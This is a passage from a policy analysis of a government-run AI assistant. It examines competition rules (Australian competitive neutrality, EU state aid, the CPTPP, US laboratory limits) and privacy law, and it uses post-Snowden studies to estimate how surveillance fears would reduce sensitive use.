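Other advantages did not breach the policy. Ministers had lent NBN Co A$19.5 billion at less than half the benchmark rate, but had exempted the loan from the policy. They had also given the company exclusive access to some radio spectrum. The office accepted this because the purpose was to build the network quickly, not to favour a company because it was government-owned. A government might use the same argument to justify giving its AI project exclusive access to public records.

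The Australian Government responded to the ruling by citing NBN Co's "unique circumstances" and describing a A$2.4 billion equity injection. Two years later, the Productivity Commission, which houses the complaints office, wrote in *Revitalising National Competition Policy* (2024) that it knew of no reply to the ruling, so it apparently doesn't count this response as one. The policy has no penalties. According to the Australian Government's *National Competition Principles* (2026), the policy and the complaints office will continue.

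### What a full-cost price does to demand

Some invented figures show what these adjustments could do to a public assistant. Suppose it has 4 million subscribers at €10 a month, which just covers the cost of running it. Its share of training costs €240 million a year, and it avoids €24 million in payroll and property taxes. It also uses €600 million of capital. With a bond rate of 5% and 7 points for high risk, the return on that capital should be 12%, or €72 million a year. (This is a pre-tax return, so it already allows for income tax.)

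| | Cost per year | Monthly price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running the service | €480 million | €10.00 |
| Share of training | €240 million | €15.00 |
| Payroll and property taxes | €24 million | €15.50 |
| Return on capital | €72 million | €17.00 |

Most of the increase comes from training. If the project had to count only avoidable costs, and would have trained the model anyway, the price would be €12 or less.

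At €17, some subscribers would leave. How many depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage of subscribers lost for each 1% rise in price:

subscribers = 4 million × (price / €10)^−e.

But €17 covers the full cost only if all 4 million subscribers stay. Training costs the same however many people subscribe, so when some leave, the rest have to pay more, and then more of them leave. The next table shows the end result. Its last column gives the time the project would take to find a fault that occurs once in 100 million requests, again assuming five requests a day from each subscriber.

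| Elasticity | Subscribers at €17 | Price that covers full cost | Subscribers at that price | Time to see the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 million | €19.90 | 2.8 million | 21 days |
| 1 | 2.4 million | €33.30 | 1.2 million | 50 days |
| 2 | 1.4 million | None | None | Never |

At the original price of €10, finding rare faults would take 15 days. With an elasticity of 1, the project loses 70% of its subscribers but can still find such faults within two months. Those who stay would probably use the assistant for demanding work, and Claude's case suggests that such users are especially valuable.

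With an elasticity of 2, no price covers the full cost, so a rule that only adjusts prices would in effect forbid the sale. This could easily happen to a general assistant, because ChatGPT and its rivals have free versions. A specialised tool for lawyers or engineers would have a better chance of covering its full cost.

The full-cost price is also stricter than the test investors have applied to OpenAI, whose customers paid for none of its research in 2025. A public project required to recover its training costs immediately would have to charge more than OpenAI did for a similar service. Australia's guidelines partly allow for this by requiring a commercial return only over a reasonable period. The Australian Government's *Intergovernmental Agreement on National Competition Policy* also tells governments to issue guidance on when the policy should apply to public start-ups.

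### European state aid

EU law generally prohibits state aid that distorts competition by favouring particular firms, unless an exception applies. A government usually has to notify the European Commission of planned aid and wait for approval. If the government pays without approval and the aid turns out to be illegal, the Commission can make the recipient repay it with interest. A free public AI assistant could still be subject to these rules if it competed in a market.

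One way to comply is to show that the money isn't aid, because a private investor would have provided it on the same terms. Suppose a government puts €1 billion into an assistant and expects €1.5 billion back after five years, a return of about 8.4% a year. If private investors would want 12% a year for the same risk, or €1.76 billion, the investment fails the test. The government can't make up the difference by citing national independence or better public services, because a private investor wouldn't profit from those.

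The test doesn't require an immediate profit, which helps an AI project, since private investors have funded OpenAI through years of losses. A government would have a strong case that it passes the test if it bought shares alongside private investors, at the same time and on the same terms. The European Future AI Initiative's €800 million in private commitments wouldn't support that case, because its laboratory will be a non-profit and can't pay investors a return.

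A public body can also invest through a commercial subsidiary. According to an OECD paper, the Commission examined a theme park investment by a subsidiary of ZDF, a German public broadcaster. The Commission concluded that the subsidiary had acted as a private investor and that broadcasting fees were not subsidising the park. An AI project could set up a company to sell its assistant, but the company would have to pay a market price for the model.

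Another exception covers services of general economic interest, such as a rural bus route that the market wouldn't provide adequately. Compensation for such a service is not aid at all if it meets four conditions, which come from the EU court's Altmark judgment of 2003:

1. The provider has a clearly defined public service obligation.
2. The government sets the method for calculating compensation in advance.
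3. The compensation doesn't exceed the net cost plus a reasonable profit.
4. The government chooses the provider by tender, or bases the compensation on the costs of a typical well-run firm.

If the payment fails one of these conditions, the Commission may still approve it as proportionate aid. But its guidance says a government shouldn't create a public service obligation where the market already provides the service satisfactorily. Companies already offer general assistants, often for free, so this exception would be hard to use for a public general assistant. It would suit an assistant in a language the labs serve badly, or one that helps disabled people use public services.

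Research aid is much easier to justify, as the Commission's approval of France's funding for Quaero shows. Under the Commission's 2022 framework, public funding for a research organisation's non-commercial work generally doesn't count as state aid. The organisation may also do some commercial work, provided this uses no more than 20% of its yearly capacity and is closely tied to its research. At Anthropic, serving customers might take up to a third of the compute, which would exceed that limit. A laboratory could probably run small paid trials under this rule, but not a mass-market assistant.

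### Selling abroad under the CPTPP

The CPTPP is a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, but not the United States or the EU. Ma (2026), in *The Dual-role Doctrine in the CPTPP*, calls the agreement's chapter on state-owned enterprises the most advanced framework so far. The chapter covers subsidies that these enterprises give as well as those they receive. A state-owned data-centre company that rented chips cheaply to a state-owned AI company could therefore break the rules even if no money came directly from the government.

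The agreement explicitly allows governments to own companies and is lenient about sales at home. Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* deems a service that a state-owned enterprise supplies within its own country not to harm other members. If a Canadian state-owned company sold a subsidised AI assistant only in Canada, Japan couldn't use the subsidy rules against Canada. If the company sold the assistant in Japan for much less than its competitors charged, Japan could object that the subsidy had caused significant price undercutting there. OpenAI couldn't bring the case because only member governments can.

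Many public projects would fall outside the chapter anyway. It covers only enterprises that mainly pursue profit, and a footnote excludes those that operate on a non-profit or cost-recovery basis. One member government must also own more than half the shares, control more than half the votes or appoint most of the board. A company that Japan, Canada and Britain owned in equal parts would not normally be covered. The definition may change, since the members agreed in November 2025 to study whether it needs updating, according to the UK Government. Wider talks on improving the agreement were still under way in June 2026, according to DFAT's *CPTPP Joint Ministerial Statement* (2026).

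### American laboratories

The United States comes closest to banning outright government sales that compete with private firms. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and most of the other national laboratories are federally funded research and development centres. The government gives them long contracts, expensive equipment and access to information that ordinary suppliers don't get. In return, federal procurement rules bar them from competing with private firms for most government contracts. The Energy Department's rules let its laboratories work for outside customers, but not in direct competition with American companies.

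Lockwood, the critic of public AI who praised these laboratories, therefore favours a structure that suits research but nearly bars commercial activity. A laboratory could license its model to companies to sell, but it would have great difficulty offering agencies or the public its own alternative to ChatGPT.

These limits come from procurement rules and departmental policy, so Congress could create a different kind of body, as it did with the Tennessee Valley Authority, which sells electricity. An agency can also promise not to compete. In 2002 the Internal Revenue Service agreed with tax software companies that it wouldn't offer its own free filing website. That promise ended in 2019, well before the IRS launched Direct File.

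### Would a public assistant help competition or harm it?

The case against subsidised rivals is that they discourage private investment. A firm that might build a better product has to compete with one that can charge below cost indefinitely. According to the Australian agreement, private businesses may leave the market in extreme cases.

This is unlikely to happen to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenue comes from all over the world. Smaller firms have more reason to worry. A subsidised European assistant might take few customers from ChatGPT but many from Mistral, a French AI company that also appeals to people who want a European supplier. A government could then spend billions on technological independence while weakening one of the few private firms that provide it.

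Defenders of a public option, including Garicano and Saa-Requejo, reply that it would limit what the leading labs can charge. This is plausible, but public competition can also raise private prices. Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2024) studied the arrival of public pharmacies in Chile, which sold the same drugs at about a third of private prices but gave worse service. People who switched to them benefited, but private pharmacies raised prices for those who stayed, probably because the customers who cared most about price had left. A cheap but inferior public assistant could likewise raise prices for businesses that still needed the best models.

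Private labs also get public help. Virginia gave up more than $900 million in sales tax on data-centre equipment in fiscal 2023, and in 2025 the Pentagon offered four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. A contract isn't a subsidy if the government gets good value, but a tax exemption is harder to distinguish from the advantages that firms object to in a public rival. The OECD's Recommendation also covers favouritism between private firms, so a government that followed it would have to examine its help to private labs as well as to public ones.

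Public bodies also have disadvantages, such as limits on pay and slow procurement. EPSU, a federation of public-service unions, published comments criticizing an earlier OECD draft for ignoring these disadvantages. Australia lets a government business subtract their cost from what it owes, but the complaints office is strict about which ones count. NBN Co claimed seven, and the office accepted only one as a current disadvantage of public ownership.

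### What a treaty would change

An international project might escape many of these rules. No single government might own enough of it for the CPTPP chapter to apply. EU state-aid law covers the resources of member states, so money that EU institutions award directly, without national governments deciding how to use it, generally isn't state aid. Even within Australia, the Productivity Commission points out, nobody has settled which government's policy applies to a business that several governments own. A treaty can also exempt an organisation from tax and lawsuits, as Intelsat's did.

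Courts have limited how far a treaty can shield a project from these rules, though. In 1994 the EU's highest court ruled that competition law did not apply to Eurocontrol, a treaty organisation for air traffic, because of the kind of work it did, not because a treaty had created it. An organisation that sold chatbot subscriptions would have a much weaker case. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that international organisations generally have the same immunity as foreign governments, which doesn't cover most commercial activity. A new project would probably need an explicit exemption, which the US Senate or Congress would have to approve.

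Private firms would strongly oppose that exemption, because it would leave them unable to complain to a regulator or sue. They could still lobby to end the whole arrangement, as Intelsat's rivals did before Congress passed the ORBIT Act. The project might last longer if it kept its research in the treaty organisation and sold through an ordinary company that paid taxes, published its accounts and could be sued.

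## Privacy law and distrust of a government-run assistant

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether her new epilepsy diagnosis means she has to stop driving, and then asks what to take to a protest outside an immigration office. Officials might want to know about either, since the government issues driving licences and polices protests. They would have to get the conversation from the company if she used a commercial assistant, but part of the government would already have it if she used a public project's assistant. She might therefore refuse to use the public one, or ask it only questions she wouldn't mind an official reading.

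A third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, according to DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and so has an interest in that result. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support.

### At an American company

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company's own terms mostly decide how long it keeps users' conversations and whether it trains on them. Anthropic, for example, keeps chats for five years if the user allows training. The federal medical privacy law covers doctors and insurers but usually not general chatbots.

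Police can compel the company to hand over the conversation. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant before giving American police the contents of a chat. Opponents in a lawsuit can get conversations too. When the New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright, a judge ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The public has no right to ask for the woman's conversation, but it could leak. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a chatbot provider called WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 chat logs in December 2024.

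### At a federal agency

If a federal agency ran the assistant, the Privacy Act of 1974 would apply. Congress passed it quickly after the Watergate hearings (Barnes and Bernstein, *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974*, 2026). The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, according to AISP's *A Privacy Act Primer* (2025), so a foreign student who asked the assistant about a protest would have less protection than a citizen who did.

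According to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, an agency may keep personal information only if it is "relevant and necessary" to an official purpose. The epilepsy question would probably pass this test if Congress had told the agency to run and improve a general assistant.

The Privacy Act forbids agencies to keep records of how a person exercises rights under the First Amendment, which protects speech, religion, the press and peaceful assembly. US Postal Service guidance lists three exceptions: a statute expressly allows the record, the person allows it, or it is relevant to authorised law enforcement. An agency whose assistant stored chats under people's names would constantly break this rule unless an exception applied. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 19% of ChatGPT users had discussed politics with it and 9% religion.

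Much of the rest of the Act applies only to a "system of records", a group of records that the agency looks up by name or another personal identifier. Records count only if the agency actually looks them up this way, according to *Privacy Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. If the agency filed conversations under random numbers and never searched them by person, the woman might have no right to see or correct hers. A federal appeals court has held that the First Amendment rule applies even outside such a system, but the record still has to identify someone.

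The Act is weakest in limiting how agencies share records. An agency normally needs consent to disclose a record, but it can announce in advance that it will share records for a "routine use", and agencies have exploited this to avoid the Act's limits, according to EPIC's *The Privacy Act of 1974*. The head of a law enforcement agency can also request a record in writing, without a warrant. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other.

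The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, may not help the woman much. Courts have long held that people lose some of its protection when they voluntarily give information to a third party, such as a bank. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for mobile-phone location records, but courts have not settled how far that exception extends to chatbots. With a public assistant, she gives her words to the government herself, so this may not count as a search.

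Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency running the assistant could withhold a user's name and medical details, but a long conversation may still identify the user. The agency also can't delete conversations whenever it likes, because federal records law requires it to follow a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

### Permission to ask for feedback

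Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must get approval from the White House office that reviews regulations before it asks ten or more members of the public the same questions (Congressional Research Service, *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information*). Full approval involves two public comment periods, of 60 and 30 days, while Cursor's whole feedback cycle takes about five hours.

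GSA's *Explore PRA* describes a fast track for approving customer feedback and product testing under the Paperwork Reduction Act. It takes 7 to 14 business days but isn't available for larger surveys that need statistical rigour. One approval can cover many rounds of the same question. The Act probably doesn't cover what people choose to type to an assistant, or whether they keep the code it writes, because the agency isn't asking everyone the same question. It might not cover a bare thumbs-up button either. The Act would therefore slow down experiments with new questions, but it wouldn't stop the project from learning from use.

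### Why European authorities need a law or consent

In the EU, anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal bases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The French regulator CNIL says in its guidance *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) that companies developing AI most often choose "legitimate interests". Improving a product can qualify as such an interest, but the interest must be lawful, the company must need the data for it, and the benefit must outweigh the harm to the people concerned, given what they could reasonably expect.

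A public authority can't use legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing personal data when it is performing its official tasks. A company using this basis may weigh its own interests against its users', but the GDPR leaves that weighing to lawmakers when an authority is involved, because the authority's powers come from legislation. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, allows authorities to use legitimate interests only for activities outside those tasks, such as managing staff.

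A public assistant would instead need one of two things:

- **A public task.** EU or national law would have to give the authority a task that requires the data. A law that said only "promote artificial intelligence" would be a weak basis for training on people's chats. A better one would name the assistant, allow training and limit how long the authority keeps conversations and who receives them.
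- **Consent.** This has to be freely given, which is doubtful when people depend on the authority. It would be easier to show if the assistant worked equally well for those who refused.

Both of the woman's questions also fall into special categories, because they reveal her health and perhaps her political opinions. A company or an authority would need a further justification to use them, such as her explicit consent or a specific law.

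The table compares what would happen to her conversation in each case.

| | American company | US federal agency | EU public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may store it? | The company, under its terms | The agency, but the protest question needs an exception | The authority, with a legal task or consent |
| Who may train on it? | The company, often unless she opts out | The agency, for an official purpose | The authority, if the law or her consent covers training |
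| Who can demand it? | Police and courts | Courts and, sometimes by letter, other agencies | Police and courts, under national law |
| Who could publish it? | Nobody by right, though it may leak | The agency, on request, without personal details | Much the same, under access-to-documents laws |

A state-owned company that sold an assistant in an ordinary market might not count as a public authority, and could then, like OpenAI, use legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing personal data. A project that the European Commission ran itself couldn't, because the separate regulation for EU institutions doesn't include that basis.

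### Under a treaty

A treaty organisation wouldn't be an American agency, so neither the Privacy Act nor the Paperwork Reduction Act would apply to it. Its immunities could also shield it from European regulators. Treaties often make an organisation's archives inviolable, which would protect a user's chats from a single member government that wanted to read them. But the organisation's immunities could also stop the user from suing if it misused those chats.

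The founders would therefore have to write their own privacy rules and set up a body to enforce them. Interpol, the international police organisation, has an independent commission that can order it to delete a person's data. An AI project could copy this, but it should also forbid member governments from obtaining users' conversations through the staff they appoint.

### What readers did after the Snowden disclosures

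In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies. Researchers could then study whether people avoid sensitive topics when they learn that a government may be watching.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, followed monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. The study fitted

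views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + b₃ × months since the disclosures.

Here b₂ measures any sudden fall in June 2013 and b₃ any change in the trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. Views of the other 47 articles immediately fell by about 24%. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month and then began to fall by about 26,000 a month.

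| Wikipedia articles | Immediate change |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | −24% |
| 30 of these that raised the most privacy concerns | −26% |
| Domestic security agencies and similar topics | −19% (not significant) |
| Infrastructure | −2% (not significant) |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

Subtracting the general fall in traffic leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles. The falls of 26% for terrorism articles and 19% for security articles aren't very different, even though only the first is statistically significant, so the comparison between them is weak. But when Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the falls became 25% and 7%. The Boston Marathon bombing may have raised interest in terrorism that April, which would exaggerate the later drop.

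Searches changed in a similar way. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. Nearly 6,000 people rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10%. In an earlier version, summarized in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), the fall within the United States was about 5%. People in other countries also searched less for personal terms such as "eating disorder", which suggests that the woman might hold back her medical question too.

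*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) found much less reaction. In the United States, interest in privacy rose briefly, then returned to its old level or below. Use of Tor, software that hides what people do online, rose for a few weeks by up to 10%, or at most 15,000 users. Facebook reported that people trusted it less but used it as often.

These results are compatible, because Preibusch mostly measured whether people protected themselves, while the other studies measured whether they avoided certain topics. Someone might keep using Google, never install Tor and still decide not to look up "dirty bomb".

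The effect also varies between people. The Brennan Center's review of American studies finds substantial changes among journalists, lawyers, writers and American Muslims. A few groups could therefore almost stop asking questions even if the average drop is 10%.

### Refusing and holding back

If people refuse to use the assistant, the project gets fewer requests of nearly every kind, and it can see this in its user numbers. It is harder to notice when people use the assistant but hold back, because the total may look normal while the project learns very little about illness, family or politics.

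The project's sensitive requests, as a share of what they would otherwise be, are

(1 − share who refuse) × (1 − share of sensitive questions that the rest withhold).

Two million regular users would probably reveal a one-in-100-million fault within a month. If nobody refused to use the assistant but people withheld 10% of their sensitive questions, a similarly rare fault in sensitive conversations would take about 33 days to find. If 60% of potential users refused and the rest withheld half of their sensitive questions, finding that fault would take five months.

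A loss the size of those in the 2013 studies would therefore do little harm. But those studies measured how people reacted when a government might be watching a private service. People who type directly into a government's assistant may hold back much more, and they can easily take a sensitive question to a rival. Chats are also more revealing than searches, as *A Conditional Companion* (2026) argues from the experiences of people with mental health disorders, who explicitly tell chatbots about their struggles.

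### Whom people say they trust

Americans don't have much trust in either AI companies or the federal government on AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracts the share who distrust an institution to use AI responsibly from the share who trust it. AI companies scored −14, and the federal government scored lower. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to use it responsibly. Regulating AI and using it are different tasks, so the eight-point gap is only a rough comparison of trust in the two.

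The party split may matter more to a public project. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency changed hands, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. A public assistant might lose many of its users after an election even if the assistant itself hadn't changed, a risk no commercial lab has to plan for.

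Trust also varies somewhat by agency. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration had a net score of +5 and the Internal Revenue Service −5. The National Security Agency scored 0, better than one might expect after the Snowden disclosures.

Other countries may be different. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between imaginary sets of AI rules. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. But people who want the government to regulate chatbots may still not want it to read their chats.

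Tran and colleagues came closest to testing that. They gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone received their conversations, and asked them to rate how appropriate this was from 0 to 100. Ratings did not differ detectably between government agencies, hospitals and big technology companies as recipients. Collecting data without telling people lowered the rating by about 4 points, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.

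This result probably makes the prospects for a public project look better than they are. Respondents also made no distinction between sharing data to fight terrorism and sharing it to improve the chatbot, so they may have disliked all sharing, or stopped reading closely by the twentieth scenario. The average score was only 38. The study also asked about passing on existing ChatGPT conversations, not about whether people would have been as open with a government in the first place.

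### Companies hold the same conversations

Defenders of a public assistant can reply that a company's assistant is hardly private. Snowden's disclosures were largely about data the government got from companies. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that women who asked chatbots about reproductive health worried about prosecution. It found no evidence that ChatGPT watches its users for the authorities, but companies have to comply with subpoenas.

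This reply is mostly right for someone the police already suspect, because they could use a warrant to get that person's records from either assistant. For everyone else, it matters more whether a company or the government runs the assistant. A company can challenge a broad demand for data in court and publish how many demands it receives, and it risks losing customers if it gives in too easily. When one part of a government asks another for data, people outside may not find out. A government can also use what it learns to cancel a licence, stop a benefit or deport someone, while a company is more likely to use it for advertising.

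The reply is stronger in Europe because American law can compel American companies to produce data they store abroad. A French user might therefore have good reason to prefer a French public assistant. The fall in personal searches outside the United States after 2013 suggests that some people care which government is watching them.

### Independent operators and bars on sharing

A government could separate the assistant from its other departments by giving an independent body sole control of the conversations. The model's developers could work inside that body, so they would still learn from how people use the assistant. In the United States, the Privacy Act covers government corporations and contractors that run record systems for agencies, so its limits would still apply. The main benefit is that the body could go to court to resist a demand for the conversations. It would need its own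 funding and directors whom ministers couldn't easily dismiss.

A law could also forbid the operator from sharing conversations. The Postal Service carries sealed letters for everyone but needs a warrant to open them, and Americans have long trusted it with private matters. A similar law for an AI assistant should require a warrant even from other government agencies, keep illegally obtained conversations out of court and let users sue.

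A later government can weaken such a law, though. Congress loosened the confidentiality of the census in 1942, and the Census Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service began giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration officials under an exception in the strict law that keeps tax records confidential. The disclosures led to several lawsuits.

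### Deletion, opt-in training and local processing

Deleting conversations quickly protects people better, because a later government then can't read them. The project could delete every conversation within days unless the user had chosen to share it for training. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, recommends a similar default, in which users opt in to longer storage. The user's express permission can also satisfy the Privacy Act's First Amendment rule and may provide a legal basis in Europe. An American agency would still need the National Archives to approve the short deadline.

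Training only on data from users who opt in leaves a project with much less data. If 10% of 2 million users agreed and each sent five requests a day, the project would probably find a fault that occurs once in a million requests within three days, but one that occurs once in 100 million would take ten months. The data would also be biased, because people would probably turn sharing off before asking about an illness.

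A small model can instead run entirely on the user's phone or computer, so there is no central copy for anyone to demand. The largest models won't fit, and the project would learn nothing from the conversations unless the device sent something back. One option is for the device to send deliberately unreliable answers. Suppose the project wants to know how often the assistant gives bad medical advice. Half the time, chosen at random, the device reports truthfully whether the user marked a response as bad. The rest of the time, it reports yes or no at random. No single report reveals much about its user, but the project can estimate the true rate:

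true rate = 2 × (share of yes reports) − 0.5.

With 100,000 reports and a true rate near one half, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. Truthful reports would give the same precision with only 25,000 people. The method works well for common problems but is useless for rare ones. In a million reports, about 250,000 would be yes by chance, which would hide a fault that occurred once. To find that fault, the project would still need some people willing to share whole conversations.
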